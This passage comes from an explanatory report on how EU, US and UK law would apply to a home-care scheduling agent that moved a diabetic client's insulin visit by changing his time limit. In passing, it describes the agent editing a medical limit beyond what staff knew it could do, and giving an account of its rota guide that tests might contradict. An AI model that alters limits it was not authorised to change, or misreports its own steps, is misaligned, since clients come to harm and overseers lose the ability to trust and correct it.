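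Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it properly. They should be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override or stop it, and remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on a machine. A screen that hid Mr Hale's old limit would be hard to defend under this article. Article 26 requires the agency to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The coordinator also lacked time, which Article 26 doesn't list, but an employer that gave her none could hardly claim to have supported her.

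Employers also have to tell affected workers and their representatives before they start using a high-risk system.

Article 73 covers serious incidents, which under the 2024 text include malfunctions that directly or indirectly lead to death or serious harm to someone's health. The provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes a likely link between the system and the harm, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident, or ten days if someone has died. An agency that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider, and then the authorities. The incident would probably qualify if Mr Hale went into intensive care, but probably not if he felt unwell for an hour and recovered.

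Under the same article, the provider must tell the authorities before its investigation alters the system in a way that could affect later work on the cause. The vendor could safely test changes on a separate copy, but if it corrected the live system without telling the authorities, it might destroy the evidence. Stopping the agent from making further changes would protect other clients in the meantime.

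Article 86 gives affected people a right to an explanation from the deployer. It covers decisions based on the output of most Annex III systems, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person believes it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. A carer who lost half her shifts to a reliability score would have a strong case. Mr Hale could try to use the same right, but the agency might reply that the late visit was a scheduling mistake, not a decision about him.

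### How long are these duties postponed?

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July the European Union postponed them through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. They now start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as many medical devices.

The delay formally covers the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, which contain Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26. It does not formally cover Articles 73 and 86, which are in a later chapter. But those two articles apply only to high-risk systems, and the article that defines such systems is also postponed, so probably no one can rely on Article 73 or 86 before December 2027.

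The delay arose partly because technical standards were late. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one of the standards for high-risk systems, which covers quality management. Until the rest appear, vendors have little official detail on what a good log should contain.

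Some schedulers may never have to comply, because a system already on the market before the new date comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. According to the European Union, selling one unit before that date also exempts later units of the same type, provided the design stays the same. A vendor could therefore sell its first reliability-ranking scheduler in November 2027 and keep selling the same design for years without complying. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

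An agent may lose this protection if its vendor replaces its language model. A new model looks like a significant change in design, but the amendment has no rule on it. A vendor might keep an older, weaker model in service rather than risk losing the protection.

Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the postponement only bought time. Yusifli, a doctoral researcher, thinks by contrast that the Act does too little about the unequal power of employers and workers, because it sets too many preconditions and borrows its approach from product safety. The preconditions are a weakness when the Act is applied to care schedulers, because ranking carers can make a system high-risk, while a two-hour delay to insulin may not affect its classification.

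Two changes in the amending law could still help Mr Hale's agency. Providers and deployers of any AI system, high-risk or not, must already take steps to help their staff understand it. An agency that never told its coordinator that the agent could edit limits would struggle to show that it had done this. Once the high-risk duties begin, the vendor of a high-risk system will also need a written agreement with its model supplier on the information and technical access the vendor needs to comply.

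### What can Mr Hale learn under data-protection law?

The GDPR applies now, however the software is classified. Mr Hale can ask the agency for a copy of his personal data, which would include the line in his care plan, the altered limit and the time of his visit. The agency normally has a month to reply. It doesn't have to hand over the whole trace, and it must protect information about Ana and other clients.

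He has a stronger right if the agency made a significant decision about him solely by automated means. The agency then owes him "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU's Court of Justice explained what this phrase means in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit check found her finances inadequate. She asked Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which had run the check, how it had reached that result.

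The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, in a form she could understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The company might be able to meet its duty by telling her how different personal data would have changed the result.

That is a counterfactual explanation, and a scheduler can produce one. The agency could tell Mr Hale that its software used a limit of 11:00, although his care plan gave 08:30, and that Ben would have visited him first under the correct limit. The words "actually applied" also mean that the agency could not simply pass on the agent's account of the rota guide if tests showed that the limit came from a form.

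The Court also held that if a company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or a court, which then weighs both sides' rights. A vendor therefore can't withhold an explanation just by calling its scheduling method confidential.

The agency's best defence is that the decision was not solely automated because the coordinator approved the rota, but that approval may not be enough. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court treated a credit score as an automated decision because lenders relied on it so heavily. European data-protection authorities also expect the person involved to have real influence over the result, so a click on a screen with no limits might not satisfy them. The agency could still argue that a late visit is not a significant decision, and the Court has not settled that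 question for home care.

Workers have used the same right with some success. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal treated Uber's system for matching drivers with rides as automated decision-making with significant effects. A carer whose income depends on which visits the software offers her could make a similar argument.

Automated decisions based on health data face tighter limits and generally need the person's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. An agency should get legal advice before it lets an agent move insulin visits with no effective human check. In November 2025, the Commission proposed changes to the GDPR's rule on automated decisions, so the agency also needs to check the current wording.

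### When do the platform-work rules cover carers?

The Platform Work Directive was written for companies that organise work through apps, including apps that families use to book carers. A business counts as a digital labour platform if it meets four conditions:

- It provides its service at least partly at a distance, by electronic means such as a website or app.
- It does so at the request of the person who receives the service.
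- Organising paid work by individuals is an essential part of the service.
- It uses automated systems to monitor workers or make decisions about them.

A traditional agency that plans regular visits under long-term care packages may not qualify as a platform, even if an agent runs its rota. An app that families use to book a carer for the same day is much closer to what the rules are meant to cover. The rules on automated management apply to both employees and self-employed workers, so a platform can't avoid them by calling its carers contractors.

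Platforms must tell workers which kinds of decisions their systems make or support, and which factors count most. They must explain individual decisions on request. If a worker asks for a review of a decision, the platform must reply in writing, with reasons, within two weeks. Only a human may suspend or close an account or end the working relationship. Platforms must evaluate how their automated decisions affect workers at least every two years.

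These rights would cover a carer who wants to know why she lost her Tuesday visits. They would not help Mr Hale, because the directive protects the people who do the work. A carer can't rely directly on the directive against a private company if her country missed the 2 December 2026 deadline, so she has to check the national law.

### Who pays when the software is defective?

The main change to compensation is the new Product Liability Directive, which expressly treats software as a product, whether the customer installs it or uses it online. An injured person can claim from the manufacturer without showing that anyone was careless, but must prove a defect, an injury and a causal link between them. The directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Earlier products stay under the 1985 rules, under which it was unclear whether software counted as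 a product.

If the vendor substantially modifies its agent after 9 December, the modified version may come under the new rules even if the original did not. The vendor also remains liable for defects its updates introduce. If the defect is in the language model, Mr Hale may also be able to claim from the model's supplier, as the maker of a component.

Claimants often can't see the evidence they need, so the directive lets a claimant who presents a plausible case ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The court must protect trade secrets and limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate. It can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an easily understandable form, so a vendor that hands over 40,000 lines of raw trace might have to explain them.

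The court must presume that the product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. The court can also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that they are likely. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

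Suppose Mr Hale spent a week in hospital and sued the vendor. He has the care plan, the time of Ben's visit and his medical records. What happens next depends heavily on the vendor's records:

| What the vendor can produce | Likely effect on the case |
|---|---|
| A log and test results that trace 11:00 to its own form | Mr Hale has strong evidence of a defect |
| A log showing that the agency set the default to 11:00 against the instructions | The vendor has a good defence, and attention turns to the agency |
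| A log that it refuses to disclose | The court presumes a defect |
| No log, because it deleted the entries after six months | Mr Hale may still get a presumption because proof is so difficult, and the vendor has little to rebut it with |

The last row is less certain than the third. The duty to disclose covers evidence the defendant has, so deleting old entries under a normal retention policy is different from refusing a court order. But a vendor with no record of the morning can't show that the agency changed the form.

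A claimant normally has three years to sue from when they knew, or should reasonably have known, about the injury, the defect and who is responsible. The manufacturer's liability usually ends ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear. A vendor that deletes every log after six months could therefore spend more than nine years exposed to claims without the logs to defend itself. It can't keep Mr Hale's health data for a decade just in case, but it could reasonably keep entries about changed medical limits for longer than routine ones.

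Under the directive, the care agency isn't liable as a manufacturer unless it substantially modified the software. A claim that the agency set up the agent badly or gave its coordinator an impossible task depends on national law, usually negligence or breach of contract. The Commission proposed a separate directive to help people prove fault in cases involving AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

### What does US law require?

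The security rule under HIPAA, the main federal law on health privacy, requires organisations to have audit controls, which "record and examine activity" in systems that contain electronic health information. Organisations must also regularly review records such as access reports. The rule covers health plans, most healthcare providers and companies that handle data for them. A home-care agency that takes only private payments and never bills insurers electronically may fall outside it.

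The rule concerns information security, so a log that shows who opened Mr Hale's record and when might satisfy it without showing why his limit changed. In Columbus, the rule would not have required an entry for a rescheduling prompt that the software never created. Organisations must keep their security policies and certain other documents for six years, but the rule sets no separate period for raw activity logs.

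Under California's AB 316, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI can't defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Neither Mr Hale's vendor nor his agency could use that defence in a Californian court.

The law does not make them automatically liable. They can still argue that the agent didn't cause the injury, that they could not have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly at fault. They could therefore use Matthias's argument about unpredictable machines to claim that the injury was unforeseeable, though a vendor whose own tests had already found wrong medical limits could not.

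From 1 January 2027, businesses covered by California's privacy law must notify workers when they use automated technology for significant decisions about them, including assigning work, and must explain the technology's logic on request. The rules apply when the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, so the quality of the coordinator's approval would matter here too.

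### What does UK law require?

The UK loosened its rules on automated decisions in February 2026. Companies can now use such decisions more widely, provided they inform people and let them comment, contest the decision and get a human to intervene. The rules apply to significant decisions with "no meaningful human involvement". Decisions based on health data still face tighter limits, similar to the EU's.

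A January 2026 report on AI agents from the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data regulator, stresses that organisations remain responsible for how the agents they build or use handle personal data. The report anticipates likely problems and is not formal guidance, so an agency can't use it to determine whether a click on 14 changes is meaningful involvement.

The Care Quality Commission (CQC), which regulates health and social care in England, has published advice for GP practices that it expects human oversight of AI and compliance with the national clinical safety standards. Older rules that don't mention AI are more useful for home care. Registered providers must keep accurate and complete records of each person's care, including the decisions they take about it. If an agent changes the time of an insulin visit and the agency can't show what the limit was before the change,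 the agency may have broken this rule, regardless of its software contract.

English providers also have a duty of candour. After certain serious incidents, they must tell the person or their representative as soon as reasonably practicable, give a truthful account of everything they know, explain what they will investigate, apologise, and follow up in writing. In home care, the duty covers incidents that a health professional judges to have caused death or lasting injury, or to have required treatment to prevent either. If Mr Hale needed emergency treatment, this duty would probably entitle his family to an explanation from the agency, even though no AI law does.

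Compensation is harder to get from a software maker in the UK than under the new EU rules. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 defines a product as goods or electricity, and it is unclear whether software supplied online counts. The Law Commission, which advises on reform, began reviewing the law in 2025. For now, Mr Hale would most likely sue the agency for negligence, and would normally have three years to start a claim. A court could order the agency to disclose its logs, but the agency may no longer have them.

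### A late visit that no strict rule covers

The real version of Mr Hale's software, in which the agent considers travel time and qualifications but doesn't rank carers, would probably not count as high-risk under the AI Act. The Act would then not require the vendor to build in automatic logs or the agency to keep them for six months. A vendor that claims an exemption for a system on the Annex III list must document its reasons, and regulators can ask to see them. But a vendor that decides its scheduler was never on the list doesn't have to document why.

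Many care agencies will therefore depend on their contracts, and access to the logs may not be enough to establish where 11:00 came from. None of the laws described here clearly requires a vendor to investigate by rerunning a step with a different form or rota guide. The Court of Justice's ruling comes closest, because a company must establish which procedure it actually applied before it can explain it.

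Product liability law avoids the problem by letting a court presume a defect that nobody has located. Mr Hale could then be compensated even if the form still set a limit of 11:00 for every other morning client.
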